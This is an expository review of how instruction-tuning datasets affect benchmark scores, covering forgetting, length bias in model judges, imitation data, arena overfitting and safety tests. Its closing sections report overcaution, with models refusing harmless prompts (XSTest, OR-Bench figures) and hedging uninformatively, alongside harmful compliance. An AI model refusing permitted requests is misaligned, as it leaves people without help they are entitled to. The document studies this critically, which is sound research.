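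Models may learn form so easily because giving response tokens full weight in the loss, as Chatterjee and colleagues suspect, encourages them to memorise patterns in the responses. In their experiments, the best weight for response tokens averaged 0.43 for IFEval, which makes explicit demands, and 0.64 for AlpacaEval. These results support their suspicion only weakly, because they chose the best weights using the benchmarks themselves.

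### Forgetting

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does. When it trains on English chats, each update moves the weights in a direction that makes those chats more probable, and the same weights also serve Arabic, Finnish and Python. For one small step of plain gradient descent, the effect on an old ability is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

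Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the two g's are gradients, the directions in which the loss on old and new text rises fastest. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the step helps the old ability too, but if they point in broadly opposite directions, the loss on old text goes up. The training set doesn't include the old text, so nothing in it corrects the damage, which can build up over thousands of steps.

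If forgetting is the cause, scores should fall on abilities the dataset doesn't train. The losses should be larger at higher learning rates and smaller when some of the earlier training text is mixed back in.

The TyDiQA losses look like a good example. GPT4-Alpaca, with almost no multilingual data, takes LLaMA 13B from 43.2 to 23.5. However, the scoring offers a rival explanation. TyDiQA uses F1, which combines precision P (the share of the response's words that are in the reference answer) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the response):

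$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is two words long, a model that replies with just those words gets an F1 score of 1. If it puts them in a correct twelve-word sentence, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 2/12 and its F1 to 0.29. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences would therefore lose much of its TyDiQA score even if it understood every language as well as before.

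Models of different sizes trained on ShareGPT help to separate the explanations:

| LLaMA size | TyDiQA, untuned | TyDiQA, trained on ShareGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 38.4 | 22.8 | −15.6 |
| 13B | 43.2 | 30.5 | −12.7 |
| 30B | 55.3 | 34.6 | −20.7 |
| 65B | 56.8 | 31.6 | −25.2 |

The two larger models lose the most, even though Wang and colleagues trained them at half the learning rate. If forgetting caused the drop, they should lose less, since a lower rate should do less damage. But if long answers limit the score, a stronger base model should lose more, and the tuned scores should level off, as they do here. Open Assistant 1 also fits this explanation. Its responses are long, and it lowers the score by 9.8 points at 13B even though it contains conversations in many languages.

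Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict the result. GPT-4's longer responses go with a larger loss, but they also mean more English tokens to train on.

I think answer length accounts for a large part of the TyDiQA losses, though some forgetting of languages other than English may also contribute. One could check this by counting how often a response contains the reference answer anywhere, and by asking the same questions in English, where only a loss from answer length would persist.

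#### Measurements of forgetting

Later experiments measure forgetting more directly by training a model on one narrow task and testing it on unrelated ones. Most compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested what it retained on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. They trained dozens of models each with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, varying the settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and scores on the old benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task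 but lowered the old scores, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with large drops.

They then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's responses π have moved from those of the starting model π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

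The sum runs over possible responses y to a prompt x, and the researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. If it shifts them to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 1.6. Both trained models always answer correctly, but the second is much further from the starting model.

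Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognised digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd and measured how well it still recognised clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

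Shenfeld and colleagues also built a special training set for the small network, with correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to the network's existing outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends partly on the dataset, which is one reason to expect that the fit between a dataset and its base model matters. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a large divergence on one task should damage others.

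Fine-tuning a model on its own initial responses can still lower its scores on other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For supervised fine-tuning, the responses came either from a larger Llama model or from the starting model itself, with wrong answers removed. Both lowered scores on the other tasks more than reinforcement learning did. Having the model write fresh responses at the start of each epoch substantially reduced these drops.

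Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which bell curves represent the old and new abilities. With two adjustable curves, simulated supervised fine-tuning moved probability from the old ability to the new one, reducing overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while reinforcement learning left the old curve largely intact. With only one adjustable curve, however, supervised fine-tuning lost slightly less overlap than reinforcement learning (0.64 against 0.70). The explanation depends on language models behaving more like the two-curve version, which is plausible, but the simulation cannot show this.

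In the more recent *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) question how much of this forgetting is unavoidable. They repeated experiments from both earlier groups with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples behind each update). On the tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, lowering both settings preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities and lowered the new-skill score by 1.03 points, equivalent to one example on the 97-example test. On Chen and colleagues' worst case of forgetting, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU questions, different settings gave a higher MMLU gain than the original and essentially no loss elsewhere.

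Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training the model on its own responses. They found that it reduced forgetting but never produced the same gain, even with ten epochs instead of two. Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Smaller batches allow more updates in the same number of epochs, so a model can still learn the new task in small steps.

I find Joshi and colleagues persuasive on the narrow point that a fixed recipe can exaggerate forgetting. They trained with three seeds per setting in these comparisons, and they show the effect in the same experiments that others had used to argue the opposite. Forgetting still happened, though. With both supervised fine-tuning and the alternative method they tested, raising the learning rate made models lose more of their old abilities, and choosing settings only by performance on the new task could select a badly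 damaged model.

Some of the losses in the Tülu study may therefore come from the training recipe as much as from the data. A lower learning rate than the one Wang and colleagues used might have kept most of the gains with smaller losses. This evidence is indirect, because the newer experiments trained already instruction-tuned models on narrow tasks, while the Tülu study trained base models on broad collections. None of the three tested whether models retained other languages, so they don't show how much of the TyDiQA loss is due to forgetting.

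A more direct test is replay, which mixes some of the earlier training text back in so that the loss again penalises changes to old abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. It also finds that some forgetting remains, because a model of a given size has limited capacity.

### Poor responses, and how to tell the explanations apart

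Self-instruct lowers all five scores at 13B. The other explanations don't easily explain this, because a dataset that trades one ability for another should raise at least one score. Wang and colleagues point to the source of the dataset's responses, the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Supervised fine-tuning copies mistakes too, so a dataset full of weak answers could lower every score.

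The Alpaca pair partly supports this idea, since GPT-4's responses raised every score except TyDiQA. But those responses were also much longer, so the gains may not come from quality alone. Self-instruct's gain on MMLU at 7B suggests that even poor answers can give a model useful practice in answering questions.

More targeted experiments could separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
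|---|---|---|
| Practice | Remove examples of the tested task and retrain | The gain disappears |
| Answer form | Rescore the existing responses by hand | The lost points return |
| Forgetting | Add pretraining text that exercises the lost ability and retrain | The loss shrinks |
| Poor responses | Have a stronger model rewrite the responses at the same length and retrain | Scores rise on most benchmarks |

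Rescoring takes by far the least compute because it needs no new training, so it makes sense to do it first. Lowering the learning rate is a less specific test because it weakens everything the model learns from the dataset, including the form of its answers.

Flan V2, SuperNI and Self-instruct each lower LLaMA 13B's HumanEval score by more than 11 points. Poor responses probably don't explain Flan V2's drop, since the model trained on it does well on MMLU. Short responses alone don't explain the drops either, because Unnatural Instructions has the shortest responses and lowers the score by only 4.7 points. The model may have lost some of its ability to program, or it may write fragments where the test needs a complete function. Retraining on Flan V2 with some ordinary code mixed in would not fully separate these explanations, since the code would also show the model what a complete function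 looks like. Reading the failed programs first would show whether they are wrong or just unfinished.

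## Open-ended chat scores given by a model judge

In most of the benchmarks covered so far, a script compares the response with a reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format can score zero. AlpacaEval has no reference answers. A model judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, so length, layout and tone can affect the score directly.

### How AlpacaEval works

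The 2023 version of AlpacaEval has 805 requests from five earlier test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's tests of helpfulness and 80 from Vicuna. The tested model answers each request, and GPT-4 chooses between its response and one from Davinci-003. The software puts the two responses in random order, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. A win rate of 50% means that GPT-4 rates the model level with Davinci-003.

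Using a single opponent has a drawback. Wang and colleagues note that it may over-reward models that happen to avoid Davinci-003's particular weaknesses.

### Win rates in the Tülu study

CoT, SuperNI and Flan V2 gave the best scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH and TyDiQA, but the 13B models trained on them did worst in open-ended chat, winning only 3% to 6% of comparisons. Training on Open Assistant 1, GPT4-Alpaca or ShareGPT gave win rates above 50%, while the other nine datasets all gave rates below 22%.

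ShareGPT's lead holds even against much larger models. The Tülu mixture joins ShareGPT with six other datasets, and the 65B model trained on it has a lower win rate than the 13B model trained on ShareGPT alone:

| | 7B, ShareGPT | 13B, ShareGPT | 65B, Tülu mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 62.4 | 70.5 | 61.8 |
| MMLU | 44.5 | 49.3 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K | 9.5 | 27.0 | 59.0 |
| TyDiQA | 22.8 | 30.5 | 56.6 |
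| HumanEval (pass@10) | 21.2 | 34.1 | 49.4 |

The 7B ShareGPT model solves fewer than one in ten GSM8K problems and the 65B model solves more than half, yet the two are level on AlpacaEval. A chat test doesn't have to measure arithmetic, and someone who wants help with a letter might prefer the smaller model. But a developer who saw only the win rates wouldn't know that the smaller model is much worse at arithmetic.

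### Length and the win rate

Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each model's responses, so repeated tokens counted only once. Across the 13B models, the average count had a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate. They also built a dummy judge that picks whichever response has more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but a linear fit to them explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates.

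Training datasets with longer responses also tend to have higher win rates. Across the twelve datasets, the rank correlation between average response length and win rate at 13B is about 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The three datasets whose responses average more than 100 tokens are the three with win rates above 50%.

One can therefore predict a model's win rate fairly well without reading its answers. But length and quality rise together in these datasets, as they do from Alpaca to GPT4-Alpaca, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length for its own sake. Wang and colleagues don't believe that it merely counts tokens. Any sensible judge would mark down a model trained on Flan V2 if it answered a request for a travel plan with a single phrase. The win rates also form two clusters, three high and nine low, and widely separated clusters can produce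 a correlation near 1 even if length predicts little within each.

Separating length from quality requires changing the length of one model's responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this by adding an instruction to the prompt. By then AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent, so GPT-4 Turbo with ordinary prompts scored 50% by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise but still give all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. Extra detail can make a response more useful, but changing the instruction moved the score by 41 points, about twice the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on the same test.

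### What human raters preferred

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to rate responses to 332 requests from the Self-Instruct and Vicuna test sets. The raters first decided whether each response was acceptable on its own, meaning it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. They then chose the more helpful of two responses or called a tie. They didn't know which model had written which response, and they could look facts up.

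Two raters independently assessed about 120 of the pairs. Their agreement was lower on preference (0.72) than on acceptability (0.84), where a pair earned half a point if only one rater chose a tie.

The raters compared the 65B Tülu model with ChatGPT, with the 7B Tülu model and with a 65B model trained only on the four human-written datasets in the mixture. Their preferences largely matched AlpacaEval. ChatGPT did better than the 65B Tülu model, which did better than the other two.

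In one case, GPT-4 gave the 7B Tülu model a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on human-written data (48.6% against 43.4%), but the human raters found the 65B model's responses acceptable more often. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence that pairwise judging can hide a model's deficiencies.

That is plausible, but the raters never compared those two models directly. They might also have preferred the 7B model's responses while marking more of them unacceptable, since the more appealing of two responses can still contain a serious error. The disagreement could come from GPT-4's judgement or from the difference between the two questions.

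The human evaluation didn't include any model trained on a single dataset. There is no human check on ShareGPT's 70.5% or Flan V2's 3.2%.

### Whether imitation teaches style or ability

In May 2023, a month before the first version of the Tülu study, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that training on ChatGPT's responses mostly teaches a model to sound like ChatGPT. They gathered responses from ShareGPT, a research collection and public Discord channels, and trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models with ChatGPT on 255 requests and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

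Adding more imitation data hardly changed these ratings. Nor did it improve on the base model's scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, and some scores fell. The models' style, however, moved quickly toward ChatGPT's:

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
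| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, so it is roughly the most an imitator could achieve. By that standard, the model trained on the largest dataset had learned nearly all of the style. Gudibande and colleagues think crowdworkers missed factual errors because the responses were confident and well organised. GPT-4's judgements showed the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

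Training on a narrow task worked much better. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before tuning and 15 after training on the broad chat data. After training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had generated to resemble the test, it scored 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31.

But Natural Questions is a poor test for separating style from knowledge, because its usual scoring requires an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference is "1969", a model that replies "The first Moon landing took place in 1969" gets no credit. Chat data encourages that kind of reply, while the synthetic pairs have answers of only a few words. Some of the 12-point gap between the two trained models therefore probably comes from style, which Gudibande and colleagues wanted to exclude.

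Wang and colleagues agree that open datasets didn't bring models close to ChatGPT, but they reply that the spread of scores across their datasets suggests imitation data can bring significant gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills.

The spread alone is weak support for this, because it includes losses as well as gains, and the largest gain, CoT's on GSM8K, came from training on human-written reasoning. Code-Alpaca is better evidence, because training on Davinci-003's responses raised LLaMA's first-try HumanEval score by more than five points at both sizes. A change in tone doesn't make a program pass its tests, though learning to write complete functions might account for part of the gain.

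For broad chat data, the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Gudibande and colleagues tested models on MMLU with five worked examples. In the Tülu study, ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score by only 1.3 points with the same number of examples, and it left the first-try HumanEval score essentially unchanged. LLaMA 7B gained 5.7 points on MMLU, which is harder to attribute to style alone. The evidence favours Gudibande and colleagues on broad imitation with models of that period, and Wang and colleagues on data aimed at a particular skill. Gudibande and colleagues' own narrow experiment also supports the second conclusion.

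### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues proposed a statistical correction for length. For each model, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the chance of winning on request x:

$$P_x = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and θ is the model's general advantage over its opponent. Δₓ is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little. The last term accounts for how easy or hard each request is for the opponent. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of winning across all requests, with the length term set to zero.

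If θ and ψ are zero, φ is 1, and the model's response is one standard deviation longer than its opponent's, the formula gives the model a 68% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance would be 50%.

The correction made scores less sensitive to instructions about length, but not equally for every model:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Difference | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed | Difference |
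|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher when it was detailed than when it was concise, down from 15. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly in points but shrank relative to the model's score. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since the concise responses may have left out useful material.

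Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request and vote on responses from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They acknowledge that the arena's voters may themselves focus on surface features, so closer agreement with them doesn't guarantee a better measure of accuracy.

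The method is least reliable for models whose responses differ most in length from the opponent's. To estimate the effect of length, it needs some responses from each model that are longer than the opponent's and some that are shorter. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can be wrong when a model lacks either kind, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. A model trained on Flan V2's short responses could easily have almost none that are longer than its opponent's.

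Dubois and colleagues demonstrated a related problem by cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters. The shortened responses had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. A safeguard they added to the regression reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Length control estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were equally long, but a user gets the short response the model actually wrote.

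Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, found that even AlpacaEval's length-controlled scores for data-selection methods correlated weakly at best with scores on IFEval, another test of instruction following.

### Tone and accuracy

Length is only one aspect of style. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions on which a model judge compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. They took one model's responses, altered them in four ways and had a judge, GPT-4o mini, score each version again:

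| Change to the responses | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because sarcasm ran through the whole response while the error affected one fact. A stronger judge might also catch more errors. But the short versions were supposed to keep every factual claim, and shortening lowered the score nearly five times as much as getting an important fact wrong.

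Feuer and colleagues also compared models trained from Llama 3 8B on different instruction datasets. They averaged the results of 19 benchmarks with reference answers into three scores and set these beside Arena-Hard. UltraChat and Magpie are collections of model-written chat:

| Training data | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Tülu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
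| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The Tülu mixture comes first on all three reference-based scores and last on Arena-Hard. Its leads in knowledge and safety are well beyond the stated margins of error, but its lead over UltraChat in instruction following is not. Magpie, which has the highest Arena-Hard score, comes last on two of the other three measures.

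Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following, but their comparison of eight leading models suggests a weak correlation rather than none. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with reference answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, these estimates are rough.

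### Training on arena data

A chat score can also rise because the training data resembles the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from the AI company Cohere. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. The rest was Cohere's own data for instruction following, languages, maths and code. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. GPT-4o judged the models' Arena-Hard responses against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

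| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. This shows that a large gain in chat score can come with no gain in knowledge. It doesn't show that arena data damages knowledge, because the MMLU differences are small, each model was trained only once, and the model with the most arena data scored higher on MMLU than the one with 30%.

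Singh and colleagues describe the gain as overfitting to the arena, and they found that 7.3% of the arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. This repetition may explain a little of the gain. But a model could also have become better at the kinds of request that arena users make, and MMLU can't rule this out because multiple-choice questions barely test chat. Human ratings of answers to requests from a different group of users would be a better test. Maths and code scores would also have helped, since the arena data replaced training examples for both.

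The paper discloses that some of its researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena's leaderboard. This conflict of interest matters more for the paper's criticism of how the arena treats different companies than for this experiment, which is simple enough for others to repeat.

Chat and benchmark scores can rise together. *Arena Learning* (2024) describes a method that generates training data from simulated arena battles between models. Over several rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a group of tests that includes MMLU, rose from 57.75 to 68.08. The method favours examples that the model being trained finds difficult, which may be why the gains extended beyond chat. But these figures compare a model before and after training, whereas Singh and colleagues compared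 two equal-sized mixtures, so additional training of almost any kind might have produced part of both gains.

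## Safety and truthfulness scores

Wang and colleagues tested their models for hateful text with ToxiGen and for common misconceptions with TruthfulQA, but they left both scores out of the average in their main table, which covers the other six benchmarks. The gaps between datasets were larger on ToxiGen than on any of those six.

### Results in the Tülu study

The table lists the datasets from least to most toxic at 13B. Lower is better for ToxiGen, and higher is better for the other columns.

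| Training data | ToxiGen, 7B | ToxiGen, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Average of the six main scores, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.4 | 82.6 | 23.6 | – |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9 | 1.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | 5.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 39.2 | 5.2 | 48.6 | 36.9 |
| Baize | 77.2 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 29.4 |
| CoT | 63.0 | 43.9 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 35.8 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
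| Alpaca | 63.2 | 58.1 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Flan V2 | 77.5 | 61.4 | 33.4 | 29.8 |
| SuperNI | 85.3 | 77.3 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| Dolly | 72.1 | 78.9 | 32.9 | 30.5 |
| Self-instruct | 89.0 | 89.3 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.3 | 92.0 | 26.7 | 30.1 |

Datasets with higher averages tended to give less toxic models. The three with the highest averages gave the least toxic models, and across all twelve datasets the rank correlation between a high average and low toxicity is about 0.62. But the averages for Code-Alpaca and Baize differ by less than a point, even though the Code-Alpaca model produced toxic text for 92% of the prompts and the Baize model for 41%.

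Code-Alpaca probably didn't make the model much more toxic. At 7B, the tuned model's toxicity score is slightly better than the base model's, and only the tuned models saw the prompts inside a chat template. A safer reading is that training on programming examples left the base model's behaviour roughly unchanged, while training on long chat replies changed it completely.

Scores in the middle of the table are unstable across model sizes. Open Assistant 1 falls from 39.2% at 7B to 5.2% at 13B, while Unnatural Instructions rises. Sampling error can't explain this, because the test has 7,000 prompts, 500 for each of 14 groups of people. Instead, models seem to change their behaviour for a whole group of prompts at once, so the 500 prompts about a group act more like one question than 500 separate ones. For example, the 7B model trained on Dolly produced toxic text for 1.2% of the prompts about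 Native Americans, and the 13B model did so for 97.2%.

#### Truthful answers that say nothing

The appendix of the Tülu study splits the TruthfulQA score into its two parts, truthfulness and informativeness:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 |
| 13B, Alpaca | 39.9 | 99.9 | 39.8 |
| 13B, GPT4-Alpaca | 69.0 | 87.5 | 56.7 |
| 13B, ShareGPT | 68.5 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
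| 30B, ShareGPT | 81.4 | 71.0 | 52.5 |

(The untuned 13B model scores 26.2 here and 23.6 in the main table. The 7B model has the same two numbers the other way round, so one of the tables has probably swapped them.)

Subtracting the last column from the first gives the share of answers that are truthful but uninformative, such as a refusal to comment. That share is 4.6% for the untuned model and 12.3% after training on GPT4-Alpaca. This increase accounts for about a fifth of GPT4-Alpaca's 38-point gain in truthfulness, and the rest comes from answers that were also informative.

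Wang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores didn't rise with model size, because larger models gave more correct facts but also hedged more. The clearest case is the 30B ShareGPT model, which is more truthful than the 13B model but has a lower combined score for truthfulness and informativeness, because 29% of its answers are truthful but uninformative.

### What a low toxicity score can hide

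ToxiGen has no such check for evasion. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

Refusals may explain the low toxicity scores in the Tülu results. ChatGPT produced toxic text for 27.7% of the prompts and GPT-4 for 10.6%, but the 13B models trained on ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca stayed below 3%. Models trained on such responses probably don't have better judgement than the systems that wrote them. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models overfitted to refusals and declined anything moderately toxic. They didn't count refusals, however, and a model trained to reply like an assistant might instead criticise a hateful statement that the base model would have continued. The classifier would mark both refusals and criticism as harmless.

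Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, or exaggerated safety. A test for it needs harmless prompts that look risky. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, such as questions about how to kill weeds or build a weapon in Minecraft, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. The unsafe prompts matter because a model that obeys every request would get a perfect score on the safe ones. The researchers read every response and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects and then answers anyway.

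Meta's Llama 2 70B chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. Without its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request), full refusals fell to 14%. Mistral's 7B model, which had no guardrail prompt, fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but complied with even the most dangerous requests. Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models reacting to particular words regardless of their meaning in context.

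Later work measures both kinds of error together. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and defined the two error rates as

$$\text{over-refusal} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance} = P(\text{unsafe response} \mid \text{harmful prompt})$$

Their tests included harmless ToxiGen prompts, which Wang and colleagues had left out. Llama 3.1 8B almost never produced unsafe text on ToxiGen, but it refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Testing the GPT4-Alpaca and ShareGPT models on the same harmless prompts would show whether they had the problem Wang and colleagues suspected.

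### How safety examples change refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how much safety data a model needs. They took 20,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca and added 100 to 2,000 unsafe instructions paired with safe responses, mostly refusals written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained LLaMA 7B on each combination using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices.

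Without the safety examples, 44 of the 50 responses to malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The other scores barely moved:

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval (first 300 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
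| 500 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 2,000 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

The first three benchmarks test reading, elementary science and everyday physical reasoning. The table shows no harm from adding safety data, but the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave exaggerated responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The table doesn't reflect this problem because none of its benchmarks contains many prompts of that kind.

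The likely cause is a gap in the training data. If nearly every prompt about killing or stealing comes with a refusal, and no harmless prompt uses those words, a model can reduce its loss by refusing whenever those words appear. Uniform refusals may make this pattern easier to learn. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found that many refusals in public safety datasets follow the same template.

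The wording of refusals may not be the main cause, though. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) tracked over-refusal during training and found that it started low and rose as the models became safer, both with Bianchi and colleagues' method and with the paper's own. The paper therefore concluded that refusal examples in the data were not responsible. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods do little to explain why models trained on correct safety labels still reject harmless requests.

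Newer safety datasets show a similar trade-off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that, for models trained for long reasoning, the SafeChain dataset led to few refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. A method called R2D gave stronger protection but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

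Across finished models, however, the two error rates are almost unrelated. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 on OR-Bench, a larger test of borderline prompts:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

This doesn't contradict Bianchi and colleagues, who changed only the amount of safety data, whereas these models differ in nearly everything. Qwen's low rates on both errors suggest that good training can largely avoid the trade-off. Airavata's high rates on both show that a model can refuse often and still be unsafe. The harmful-compliance figures are less certain than the over-refusal figures because the study's two model judges disagreed much more about them.

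### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Training a safe model on instruction data can make it less safe, even if none of the data is harmful, because the model can lose its ability to refuse harmful requests, just as it can lose other abilities.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,000 harmful questions and used a classifier to measure the share that received a harmful answer. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answered 16.7% of them harmfully. Three reasoning models that other developers had trained from it answered 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4% harmfully. Those developers wanted better reasoning and had no reason to weaken safety.

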